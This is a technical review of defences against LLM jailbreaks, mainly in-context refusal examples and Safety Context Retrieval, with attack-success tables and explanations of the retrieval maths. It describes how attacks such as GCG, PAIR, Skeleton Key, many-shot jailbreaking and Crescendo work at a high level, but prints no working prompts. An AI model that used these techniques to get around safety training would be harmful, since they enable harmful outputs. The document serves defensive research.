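# Defending language models against new jailbreaks with retrieved safety examples

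## Jailbreaks and the ways of defending against them

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Safety training, the part that teaches refusal, relies mostly on people or other models judging which of several answers is better. It leaves the model inclined to refuse requests such as help with fraud. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make the model give an answer that its safety training taught it to refuse. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to mobile phones, where it meant getting around the manufacturer's limits on what owners could install.

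Retrieval-based defences keep a *library* of examples made from known jailbreaks. When a prompt comes in, the system looks up the most similar examples and shows them to the model, or to a separate filter, before the user gets an answer. These defences are attractive because developers can respond quickly to a newly reported attack by adding a few examples to the library, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training sets).

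Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of computer security survey). The attacker starts with a harmful request $P_{harm}$ that the model $M$ refuses, applies a transformation $T$ to it, and sends the resulting prompt $P_j = T(P_{harm})$. The jailbreak succeeds if a human or automatic judge finds that the response $R = M(P_j)$ does what the original request asked for.

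Often $T$ is a *jailbreak template*, a fixed text with a slot for the request. One good template works for any number of requests, so most people who use it don't have to devise a jailbreak themselves. Templates also help the defender, because a system that recognises one can block every request that uses it.

### Why new jailbreaks keep appearing

The usual explanation for why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives. A model is trained to produce likely text and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other so that the model complies instead of refusing. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a far broader range of text than safety training, so the model understands some kinds of input that it has never been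 trained to refuse.

If this explanation is right, making models larger will not solve the problem. Size does not change the conflicting objectives that training optimises, and a more capable model understands more kinds of input that the safety examples would have to cover. Wei and colleagues supported the idea by using it to design attacks, which worked for most of the harmful requests they tried on leading models of early 2023. These results show that the two weaknesses were real, but not that they account for every jailbreak. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the pair as a prominent hypothesis and the specific reasons for the failures as poorly understood.

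People also share jailbreaks online. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. The 1,405 jailbreaks among them came from 803 accounts. Of these accounts, 632 posted only one jailbreak, while 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days.

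Shen and colleagues also tested a selection of these prompts, taken from the larger families, on three versions of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. The prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version, but only 10.3% on the November version, to which OpenAI had apparently added an unannounced safeguard. Rewording the prompts brought the average back up to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. The models are long out of date, but retrieval defences are meant to shorten this same sequence, in which an attack spreads, the developer blocks it, and a variant gets through.

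Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one jailbreak that works, while defenders have to block all of them, including those nobody has found yet. Xu and colleagues partly attribute the lag in defence research to this imbalance, and their comparison tables list 34 attacks and 20 defences. These counts are a rough guide at best, since they partly reflect what researchers prefer to publish.

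### Two meanings of "in the wild"

Researchers often write about "in-the-wild" jailbreaks, but they do not all mean the same thing by the term. Shen and colleagues use it for prompts that real users wrote and shared. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, use it for any attack that the defence has not yet identified, whoever invented it.

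A jailbreak can be in the wild without being new to a defence, or the reverse. One of the most effective prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection had been online for over 240 days, so it was in the wild by their definition, but it would not be new to any defence whose developers had read the same forums. Conversely, Chen and colleagues simulate in-the-wild attacks by taking published techniques and treating them as new to the defence. This is a sensible way to test how quickly a defence can learn, but a good score is not evidence of how it would handle the prompts that real users are circulating.

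### Three places to intervene

A developer who wants to stop jailbreaks can change the model's weights, put a guard before or after the model, or change the text in the prompt. Surveys divide the field more finely. Xu and colleagues sort defences into five stages, while Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, sort them by timing, according to whether they check the input, the output or both. The broadest survey, Hong, Wu and colleagues' *SoK* (2025), covers 272 studies in a collection last updated in May 2026. It separates defences that detect an attack from those that act to neutralise it, and lets one method carry several labels. The division into weights, guards and prompt text cuts across all these schemes and shows what a developer must change when a new attack appears.

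**Changing the weights** means fine-tuning the model, or training it further on chosen examples, until the model itself refuses the attack. This is the largest group in Xu and colleagues' table, with 7 of the 20 defences. It adds little or no overhead per query, and the protection stays with the model. But each model must be trained separately, which takes data, computing power and expertise. Chen and colleagues add that fine-tuning each time an attack appears can lead to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model learned before.

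**A guard** is a separate classifier that checks prompts or answers and can block them; many papers call it a filter. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a *SoK* on guards, define it as a function that returns "allow" or "block", with a stock refusal replacing the answer whenever it blocks. An attacker must therefore get the exchange past the guard and also get the model to comply. The guard does not change the model, so answers to ordinary questions keep their quality unless the guard blocks them.

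Wei and colleagues argue that a safeguard should be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, because a disguised request can get through if the model understands it and the guard does not. This objection applies especially to small guards. Hong and colleagues point out that when a model can use tools, a guard that checks its answer cannot undo an action the system has already taken.

**The prompt** is the easiest place to add a defense. Developers can add safety instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that precedes every conversation) or place worked examples of refusal before the user's message. Neither method requires access to the weights, so the same text can be used with different models. Hong and colleagues warn that the effect of safety prompts depends heavily on their exact wording. The added text also takes up room in the model's input and requires extra computation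 on every query.

Xu and colleagues' scheme has one more stage, where the defence intervenes during generation, for instance by changing how the model picks the next word. This usually requires access to the model's internals. This stage matters less here because retrieval supplies text, which has to go into a prompt or a guard.

Chen and colleagues criticise existing defences for being *static*, meaning that their examples, rules or weights stay the same when a new attack appears. A developer can update any of these, but updates can take different amounts of work, and retrieval is meant to reduce that work.

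### How retrieval works

Developers first used retrieval to supply language models with facts. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. A retrieval defence uses the same method with a collection of attacks.

The search usually relies on *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model whose training gives similar texts similar lists. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. A common measure of similarity between lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

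$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose an incoming prompt has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the library holds one entry at (0.6, 0.8) and another at (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the similarity is just the sum of the products: 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for one entry, and −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 for the other. The system retrieves the entry that scored 0.96.

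The defence retrieves the $K$ best matches, where the developer sets $K$ to a small number. If it works through the prompt, it puts those entries before the user's query $q$, and the model answers the sequence $[c_1, \dots, c_K, q]$. Each entry, which Chen and colleagues call a *safety context*, pairs a harmful request, often already in its jailbreak wrapping, with a safe reply. If the defence works through a guard, the classifier receives the retrieved examples alongside the prompt it must judge. To add an attack to either kind of defence, the developer computes embeddings for a few new entries and stores them.

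Retrieving safety examples by similarity has a weakness, because prompts can be similar in different ways. Two prompts may have close embeddings because they ask about the same subject, or because they use the same template around quite different subjects. A defence against a new template needs to match prompts by template, but an embedding model trained for ordinary document search is not specifically trained to favour such matches. Experiments are needed to determine which kind of match a given system finds.

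The surveys don't treat retrieval as a separate category. Hong and colleagues, for example, classify RePD, which retrieves known attack templates, as prompt modification, alongside methods that paraphrase the user's text. This is reasonable because retrieval is a way of choosing what goes into a prompt or a guard and doesn't add a fourth place to intervene. However, we can learn very little about retrieval from averages for a whole category of defences.

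### Attack success rate and false refusal

Two numbers recur in nearly every evaluation. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. With $S_k = 1$ when attempt $k$ succeeds and 0 when it fails,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k .$$

If a model gives 12 harmful answers in 100 attempts, the attack success rate (ASR) is 12%. Some papers instead report the relative drop in ASR. If the same attacks succeeded 48 times without the defence, the drop is (48 − 12)/48, or 75%. That sounds better than a 12% ASR, although both figures describe the same result.

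A *false refusal* occurs when a system refuses or blocks a harmless request. If the system refuses or blocks 6 of 200 harmless requests, its false refusal rate is 3%. Wang and colleagues call this the false positive rate when a guard blocks the requests.

Neither number is very informative alone. Xu and colleagues note that a defence which always returns safe, empty text can still score as robust. Hong and colleagues tested a similar defence, a crude filter that scans answers for refusal-like wording and for listed phrases. Across six models and 16 attacks, it cut the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also raised refusals of harmless multiple-choice questions by 68.0 percentage points.

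The judge is the least visible source of variation. Mao and colleagues list five kinds in use: human raters, a commercial toxicity scorer called Perspective API, language models, keyword matching, and custom schemes. Keyword matching looks for stock refusal phrases, so it can count a harmless reply without an apology as a successful attack and miss a harmful reply that opens with a disclaimer. Judges built on language models can change their verdicts depending on the context they are given. Hong and colleagues scored the same saved outputs from one attack twice, using the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The classifier marked 83% to 94% of the outputs as harmful when given the attacker's full prompt as context, but only 3% to 18% when given the plain original request. Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about which of these the judge should receive.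 Their definition of a jailbreak gives the judge the original request, while their formula for ASR gives it the jailbreak prompt, perhaps through a slip of notation.

The choice of judge can determine whether a defence appears to help. When Hong and colleagues tested an optimised safety prompt, the attack success rate rose by 3.2 points according to their main judge but fell by 2.0 points according to the keyword judge. They had no human labels, so they could not tell which judge was more accurate.

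The choice of attacks matters as much. In the same experiments, OpenAI's gpt-5.2 had an average ASR of 4.7% over 16 attacks, but the strongest attack reached 41.8%. Leaving that attack out would have made the model look much safer. A fixed list also leaves out adaptive attackers, who design their attacks with knowledge of the defence. A low ASR does not always mean a model is safe, either. The small model Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain harmful requests but to only 24.8% after the attacks had rewritten them, in part because it could no longer understand the prompts.

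Shen and colleagues drew their harmful requests from OpenAI's usage policy of the time, which covered political lobbying as well as crime. Without any jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of the questions about illegal activity and 96.7% of those about lobbying. Jailbreaks raised the rate for illegal activity to 51.7% and slightly lowered the rate for lobbying, to 89.6%. An average across these topics therefore depends heavily on how many questions there are about each.

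False refusal rates also depend on which harmless prompts are used. The filter that added 68.0 points of refusals on multiple-choice questions added 29.5 on open-ended tasks. Prompts that merely sound dangerous are a harder test than everyday ones, and a defence tuned on one kind may do badly on the other, an example of distribution shift. A defence can also make answers worse without causing many more refusals. One that reconstructs the user's prompt before answering raised refusals on the open-ended tasks by only 2.6 points on the same six models, but the share of instructions the models followed correctly fell by 60 points on one of the two benchmarks.

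Some refusals can't be clearly classified as correct or mistaken. Shen and colleagues put harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1, inside jailbreak prompts that had stopped working, and the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused those too. Someone testing a guard could reasonably count this as a false refusal, because the question is harmless, or as a correct block, because people rarely use jailbreak prompts by accident.

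## Fixed refusal examples in the prompt: In-Context Defense

The simplest way to use safety examples is to put the same few before every query, without any search. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* and named it In-Context Defense. (Their lead author is not the Wei who wrote *Jailbroken*.) It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. If a prompt shows three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", the model will usually label a fourth in the same way. Most developers use this to teach one particular task, but Wei and colleagues wanted to change how a model treats harmful requests in general, so their examples need not share a subject with the query.

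To build the defence, a developer collects $k$ harmful requests, sends them to a safety-trained model without any jailbreak, and keeps the refusals that come back. In one sample prompt, the request is for a bomb-making tutorial, and the reply declines because bombs are illegal and dangerous. The defended system is

$$g(x) = f([x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x]).$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $x$ is the user's query, each $x_i$ is a stored harmful request, and $y_i$ is the refusal that goes with it. The square brackets join the texts in the order shown. The defended system $g$ is the same model with a longer prompt. With $k = 2$, the prompt contains two harmful requests and their refusals, presented as earlier turns of the conversation, followed by the query. Developers who use the model through someone else's interface and can't control its system prompt can still add these turns.

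### The original tests

Wei and colleagues tested three small open models and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, using harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list of about 500. They scored replies by looking for stock refusal phrases and running the HarmBench classifier, and a person decided when the two disagreed. They used two attacks: GCG-T, which appends a string that the attacker has optimised on other models, and PAIR, which has a second language model rewrite the prompt over several rounds. For comparison, they ran Self-Reminder, which puts a safety instruction in the system prompt. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

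| Model | GCG-T, no defence | GCG-T, Self-Reminder | GCG-T, two refusals | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, Self-Reminder | PAIR, two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60 | 39 | 4 | 59 | 50 | 48 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 14 | 0 | 26 | 25 | 2 |
| Qwen-7B | 35 | 32 | 21 | 43 | 34 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 2 |

Two refusal examples reduced attack success more than the safety instruction did in almost every case. A single example achieved much of the reduction, cutting GCG-T's success rate on Vicuna from 60% to 12%. But PAIR still succeeded in nearly half of its attempts on Vicuna. The GPT-4 result for GCG-T is weak evidence for the defense, because that attack rarely worked on GPT-4 even without it.

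The protection was weaker when the attacker could see the model's weights and optimise the attack with the refusals already in the prompt. Against this version of the suffix attack, called GCG, two refusals lowered the average attack success rate for the three open models from 65% to 40%.

Ordinary performance barely changed. Vicuna's score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, fell from 70.3 to 69.8, GPT-4's rose slightly, and answers took at most 2% longer. Wei and colleagues conclude that their method avoids the false refusals that filters produce, but their tests don't establish this. GLUE and their other benchmark, MT-Bench, measure general ability. Neither concentrates on harmless questions that sound dangerous, which are the ones a model would probably refuse by mistake after reading two refusals.

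### Why a few examples change refusals

The same paper offers a theory of why so few examples are enough. It treats the model $\mathbb{P}$ as a blend of two imaginary models, one that gives harmful answers ($\mathbb{P}_H$) and one that gives safe answers ($\mathbb{P}_S$):

$$\mathbb{P} = \lambda\,\mathbb{P}_H + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{P}_S .$$

Safety training makes $\lambda$ small but not zero. The text in the prompt is evidence about whether text is being drawn from $\mathbb{P}_H$ or $\mathbb{P}_S$. A refusal is more than $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely under $\mathbb{P}_S$ as under $\mathbb{P}_H$, where $\Delta$ measures how sharply the two differ. These factors multiply, so after $k$ refusals the whole prompt is at most $e^{-k\Delta}$ times as likely under $\mathbb{P}_H$ as under $\mathbb{P}_S$.

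Wei and colleagues show that the expected harmfulness of the blend, on a scale from 0 to 1, then exceeds that of the safe model by at most $\frac{2}{1-\lambda}e^{-k\Delta}$. To keep this excess below a chosen $\epsilon$, it is enough to have

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\,\ln\frac{2}{(1-\lambda)\,\epsilon}.$$

With the invented values $\lambda = 0.01$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the right-hand side comes to 1.85, so two refusals suffice. For an attacker pushing the model towards harmful answers, $\lambda$ replaces $1-\lambda$ in the formula. The result is then 4.15, so the attacker would need five harmful examples. The experiments likewise found that one or two refusals had a clear effect, while attacks by example needed more examples. The agreement is only qualitative, because nobody measured $\lambda$ or $\Delta$.

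The theory also assumes that earlier conversation has no effect on what either imaginary model would answer, and that both models are equally likely to produce the user's messages, so that only the answers count as evidence. Jailbreaks make both assumptions less plausible. An attacker can break the second by writing messages that contain made-up harmful answers. Each of those answers multiplies the odds in favour of $\mathbb{P}_H$, so ten of them should outweigh two refusals.

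That is roughly what happened on Vicuna. Two refusal examples cut the success rate of an attack with one harmful example from 8% to 1%, but cut that of an attack with ten only from 87% to 56%.

This theory also implies that the position of the refusals in the prompt doesn't matter, because the order of the factors doesn't change a product.

### Fixed examples against an unfamiliar attack

In-Context Defense is a static defence because the developer chooses the examples once. In the paper that introduced Safety Context Retrieval, which looks up examples for each query, Chen and colleagues tested how well fixed examples work against an attack they were not made for. They used Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that Microsoft publicised in June 2024, on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tried two sets of examples, one with refusals of plain harmful requests, the usual kind, and one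 with refusals of requests wrapped in a different published jailbreak, ReNeLLM.

| Defence | Llama-3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 42.9 | 65.3 | 53.4 |
| In-Context Defense | 32.6 | 48.0 | 41.2 | 40.6 |
| In-Context Defense with ReNeLLM examples | 38.8 | 40.8 | 48.0 | 42.5 |

Both sets helped a little, but the attack still worked about four times in ten with either one. Showing the model a jailbreak that didn't match the attack was no better than showing it plain requests. Each figure comes from only about 100 test prompts, so the differences between the two sets are too small to rank them. The apparent harm to Qwen2.5 is also too small to be conclusive, since the rise in attack success from 42.9% to 48.0% amounts to roughly five extra successes.

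Fixed examples can still help against unfamiliar attacks. In the same paper, ordinary In-Context Defense reduced the success rate of ReNeLLM from 58.3% to 20.3%, and that of an attack that translates requests into Marathi from 13.3% to 1.7%. Of the three attacks, Skeleton Key was the hardest for it to defend against. A developer can't know in advance how well fixed examples will work against the next attack, which is the argument for adding examples of that attack once someone reports it.

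### Examples alongside a safety instruction

Few developers would rely on refusal examples alone, and most systems already have a system prompt, often with a line about safety. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) studies how refusal examples interact with two styles of system prompt. A role prompt describes what the model is ("You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant"), while a task prompt describes what it should do ("Your task is to provide helpful, accurate, and safe responses").

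They added three example exchanges to each, either harmless ones, such as a question about the capital of France, or refusals of harmful requests. They applied six known jailbreaks to each of the 520 requests in AdvBench and scored the replies with a guard model, Qwen3Guard. The table gives the percentage of safe replies, which is 100 minus the ASR.

| Model | No defence | Role | Role + harmless | Role + refusals | Task | Task + harmless | Task + refusals |
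|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 52.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

With a role prompt, refusal examples helped three of the four models that answer directly and slightly hurt the other. With a task prompt, they hurt three and did not change Llama-2's score. In the worst case, harmless examples lowered Qwen-7B's score from 96.5% to 75.3%, below its score with no defence. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, where it writes out its thinking before it answers, did worse with every combination.

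Wang and colleagues summarise this as opposite effects, a gain of about 2 points for role prompts and a loss of 6.6 to 8.7 points for task prompts. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the role averages leave out the reasoning model and the task averages include it. Without that model, the role prompt still shows a small gain, 1.4 points with harmless examples and 2.2 with refusals, and the task prompt still loses about 7 points with either.

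However, across all four benchmarks, with the reasoning model included, both kinds of example slightly lowered the safety of role prompts, by 0.6 and 0.9 points on average, and the results varied by several points from case to case. The warning about task prompts is therefore better supported than the advice to add examples to role prompts.

Wang and colleagues explain the gain much as the 2023 theory does, by arguing that safe examples add evidence that a safe assistant is speaking. They attribute the loss to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text as it produces each word. The weights sum to 1, so every added example leaves less weight for the instruction. If the weight were spread evenly, a 30-word instruction followed by 90 words of examples would get a quarter of the total.

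This doesn't explain why the two styles differ, because a role prompt is in the same position and loses weight in the same way. Both prompts also tell the model to refuse harmful requests, so they are less distinct than their names suggest. The evidence account does not easily explain why, with a role prompt, harmless exchanges raised Pangu's score slightly more than refusals did, since a correct answer about Paris is little evidence that the speaker is safe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanisms are hypotheses and that they tried only sets of three examples. They also never tested examples without a safety instruction, so the study is not a direct test of In-Context Defense.

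### One example at the end of the prompt

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with harmful questions and answers before asking the real question. The ten-example attack on Vicuna, which two refusals at the start of the prompt only partly blocked, was a small version of this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) respond with SafeEnd in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. SafeEnd adds a single fixed refusal example after the query. If $C$ is the text the attacker has built up, $x$ the query and $S^*$ the safety example, the model reads $(C, x, S^*)$, whereas with In-Context Defense it would read $(S^*, C, x)$. The safety example is just a question about bypassing security checks and a short refusal.

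The refusal example worked much better at the end of the prompt than at the start or in the middle. On Llama-3.1-8B, a many-shot attack with 32 harmful examples succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defence. The refusal example lowered this to 58.0% when placed at the start, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns of conversation, succeeded 77.0% of the time without a defence, and 71.5%, 55.8% and 0.0% of the time with the refusal example in those same positions.

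Chen and colleagues also tested In-Context Defense with ten refusal examples. Across four attacks and two sets of harmful requests, it lowered Llama's average attack success rate only from 76.7% to 66.5%, while SafeEnd kept all eight results below 5%. On GPT-4o, Crescendo's success rate with AdvBench requests fell from 100% to 0%.

The undefended figures are slightly uncertain because the paper gives 63.5% for 32 harmful examples in one place and for 64 in another. This hardly matters, since the gap between the start and the end is more than 50 points.

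Placing a refusal right before the answer apparently did not make the model refuse everything. Llama's false refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1 to 77.8.

The explanation is less convincing than the result. Chen and colleagues tracked the model's internal state for one harmful query as they added harmful examples before it. With one example, the state lay among those of harmful prompts, which the model refuses. With 16, it lay among those of harmless prompts. They interpret each example as a small, temporary training step, and argue that the refusal provides a step in the opposite direction:

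$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \Delta Z_{harm}(x) + \Delta Z_{safe}(x),$$

where $\Delta Z(x)$ is the total shift in the state at the query, and the terms on the right are the shifts due to the attacker's text and to the safety example.

But a sum, like the product in the 2023 theory, is the same in any order, so it can't explain the effect of position. A more basic problem is that models such as Llama process text from left to right, so text after the query can't change the internal state at the query itself. A refusal placed after the query has to act later, as the model starts its answer. A simpler guess is that the most recent text influences the model most, though the experiments don't isolate this.

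A developer can expect little protection from refusals at the front of the prompt once an attacker can put a lot of text after them. Wei and colleagues had already suggested placing refusals after an existing conversation, but they did not report a test. It is unclear how far this finding applies to short jailbreaks, because the placement test covered one small model and two attacks that build up a long context. Chen and colleagues call for trials against more adaptive attackers.

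The same question applies to Safety Context Retrieval, which also puts its examples before the query. Its prompt opens with a task-style instruction, the kind that examples weakened in the February study. However, between the last example and the query, Chen and colleagues repeat the instruction to answer safely. Wang and colleagues did not test a prompt with such a reminder.

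## Safety Context Retrieval: how it works

Safety Context Retrieval, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2025, replaces the fixed refusals of In-Context Defense with refusals that the system looks up for each query.

### The algorithm

The method needs a model $f$ that answers users, a search function $g$, a supply of harmful requests, and a trusted model $F_S$ that replies to such requests safely. A setup step (1) runs first, and then an update step (2a) and an answering step (2b) run in parallel for as long as the system is in use.

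**Step 1** fills the library $M$. The developer collects $N$ harmful requests, gets the trusted model's reply to each, and stores the pairs $[p_k, F_S(p_k)]$. These are plain requests, with no jailbreak around them. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 and took them, refusals included, from WildJailbreak, a public dataset for safety training. According to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the dataset, GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests in 13 categories of risk and GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals, so the library holds nearly all of them. The dataset also has 82,728 harmful requests in jailbreak form, which Chen and colleagues left out. (They write in their introduction that the library starts with "a group of common jailbreaks", but their algorithm and experiments both start with plain requests.)

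**Step 2a** begins when someone identifies a new attack $a_i$. The developer samples $n$ harmful requests, wraps each one in the attack, and adds the pairs

$$c_j^i = [\,a_i(p_j),\; F_S(p_j)\,], \qquad j = 1, \dots, n.$$

Each pair contains the jailbreak prompt and the trusted model's reply to the plain request. The jailbreak is probably new to the trusted model too and might work on it, but most safety-trained models reliably refuse an undisguised request. In their February 2026 study of system prompts, Wang and colleagues also sent the plain AdvBench requests to eight models. Six gave safe replies more than 94% of the time, but DeepSeek-7B-Chat did so only 54.8% of the time, so the choice of trusted model still matters.

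Chen and colleagues expect tens of pairs to be enough for each attack, and used 100 in their main experiments. They describe the step as automatic apart from a light human check of the replies. One sample pair suggests that this check is useful. The reply declines to "help user enhance the code", but a plain harmful request would not have mentioned code, so the trusted model had apparently read the wrapped version. If a jailbreak worked on the trusted model, a harmful answer would enter the library as an example of good behaviour unless the check caught it.

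In **Step 2b**, the search $g(q, M)$ returns the $K$ pairs most similar to a user's query $q$ (usually $K = 4$), and the model $f$ answers with those pairs placed before the query. The system does this for every query, including harmless ones, because no earlier step checks whether a query looks suspicious.

### The prompt

The retrieved examples go into a fixed prompt template, between an opening instruction to help "in a safe and ethical manner" and a reminder just before the query. The four examples are numbered, and each contains a user's prompt and an assistant's refusal.

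In Chen and colleagues' printed sample, all of this is in a single user message. In-Context Defense instead presents its refusals as earlier turns of the conversation. The theory behind that method holds that past refusals work as evidence about who is speaking. If so, a refusal quoted as text might be weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues don't compare the two formats.

The frame also oddly introduces the pairs as "examples of what you should not do". That phrase fits the user's request in each pair, but the assistant's response is a refusal, which is what the model should do. The defence worked anyway, though a clearer sentence would be easy to try.

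### Finding the nearest pairs

Chen and colleagues compared prompts using Alibaba's *gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct*, an embedding model built from a language model with 7 billion parameters. It is about as large as the models it helped to protect. It turns each text into a list of 3,584 numbers, accepts very long inputs, and works in many languages.

The system embeds only the prompt in each pair, so the wording of the refusals has no effect on the search. It stores the embeddings as the rows of a matrix, which holds about 179 million numbers for 50,000 entries, and compares each incoming query with every row.

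Chen and colleagues do not name their similarity measure. Cosine similarity is a reasonable guess, since Alibaba's sample code computes it and *Recent advances in text embedding* (2024) gives it as the measure for this family of models.

This toy example uses invented embeddings of three numbers each to show what an update does. All the embeddings again have length 1. The library starts with only the two plain requests in the table, and a user sends a new jailbreak whose embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

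| Library entry | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request A | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 |
| Plain request B | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 |
| Added later: a different request in the new jailbreak | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 |

Before the update, the search ranks A first, and the model receives the refusal of a loosely related request. The developer then adds the third entry, which scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The scores of A and B don't change, but the search now ranks the new entry first, so the model receives a refusal of the same jailbreak. With $K = 2$, the model would receive the new pair and A, but no longer B.

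### How often the search finds the right attack

An update is useful only if the search finds the few new pairs among tens of thousands of old ones. Chen and colleagues tested this with ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key and the Marathi translation attack. They added varying numbers of pairs for an attack to libraries of between 500 and 50,000 entries, sent in test prompts that used the same attack, and checked whether the four retrieved pairs were for that attack.

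For ReNeLLM and Skeleton Key, accuracy approached 100% once the library held 8 to 16 pairs for the attack. Some of this increase is inevitable, since four places can't all hold matching pairs until the library has at least four. But if the search picked entries at random from a library of 50,000 with eight matching pairs, only about one place in 6,250 would hold a matching pair.

The likely reason is that a jailbreak template makes up most of the text of any prompt that uses it. Two such prompts can ask about unrelated subjects and still share most of their words. A simple model shows when this is enough. Suppose that the embedding of a wrapped request is $a\,t + b\,s$, where $t$ stands for the template, $s$ for the subject, both have length 1 and are at right angles, and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. Two candidates in the library then compete for first place:

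- a stored jailbreak with the same template and an unrelated subject, whose similarity to the query is $a^2$;
- a plain request on the same subject, whose similarity to the query is $b = \sqrt{1 - a^2}$.

The template match wins when $a^2 > \sqrt{1 - a^2}$, or $a^2$ above about 0.62. If the template's share $a^2$ is 0.8, the template match scores 0.80 and the plain request on the same subject scores 0.45. If the share is only 0.4, the plain request wins by 0.77 to 0.40. Real embeddings do not split this cleanly into two parts, but the model gives one reason the size of the library might matter. A larger library is more likely to hold a plain request on exactly the query's subject, which would compete more strongly with the template match. It is a good sign for the method that a handful of templated requests were still retrieved from a library with 50,000 plain ones.

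Measurements in *WildTeaming at Scale* fit this picture, although their purpose was to compare how varied the results of different attack methods are. AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks that people have written, produced successful prompts with an average similarity to one another of 0.95 to 0.97, even though they carried different harmful requests. For PAIR, which has a language model rewrite each request, the average was only 0.53 to 0.54. The paper counts two attacks as different when their similarity is below 0.75. By that standard, AutoDAN's prompts are near-copies, while PAIR's have little in common. The scores would probably be somewhat different with Alibaba's embedding model, but a gap this wide is unlikely to vanish.

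A developer who adds 16 PAIR prompts to the library therefore can't assume that the search will retrieve them when another PAIR prompt arrives. It may well return requests on the same subject instead. Chen and colleagues did not include PAIR in their study of retrieval accuracy.

The translation attack doesn't have a shared template either, and its retrieval accuracy was lower. Chen and colleagues attribute this to multilingual prompts already in the library, which the search could return but which didn't count as matches. Another possible cause is that multilingual embedding models tend to place a text near its translation, so a request in Marathi lands close to its English version. In either case, the search still retrieves a relevant refusal. The lower accuracy evidently did little harm, because none of the translated test prompts succeeded against the full defence.

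Chen and colleagues wanted to test whether the search can find the right attack among many types, but their test was easier in one respect than searching a long-running library would be. The entries they describe in the background library are plain harmful requests, and a long templated prompt stands out among those. After a few years of updates, a library might hold hundreds of templates, many of them variations on one another, which the search would have to tell apart. Confusing close variants might not matter much, since a refusal of a similar jailbreak could work almost as well. But confusing quite different templates could leave the model poorly protected, since Chen and colleagues had already found that *fixed* ReNeLLM examples gave little protection against Skeleton Key.

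Changing the search instruction might improve retrieval without any new data. Alibaba's model takes a short instruction with each query that describes what to look for. The standard instruction is to find passages that answer a web search, and Chen and colleagues do not report using their own. An instruction to find prompts with the same structure, regardless of subject, might favour template matches, but nobody has tested this here.

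### A library that holds only refusals

The search always returns $K$ pairs, however poor the match, and every pair in the library contains a refusal. In the toy example, a harmless query at (0, −0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.28 to plain request B and of zero or less to the other two entries. The search returns B as the closest match, so the model reads a refusal before it answers the harmless query.

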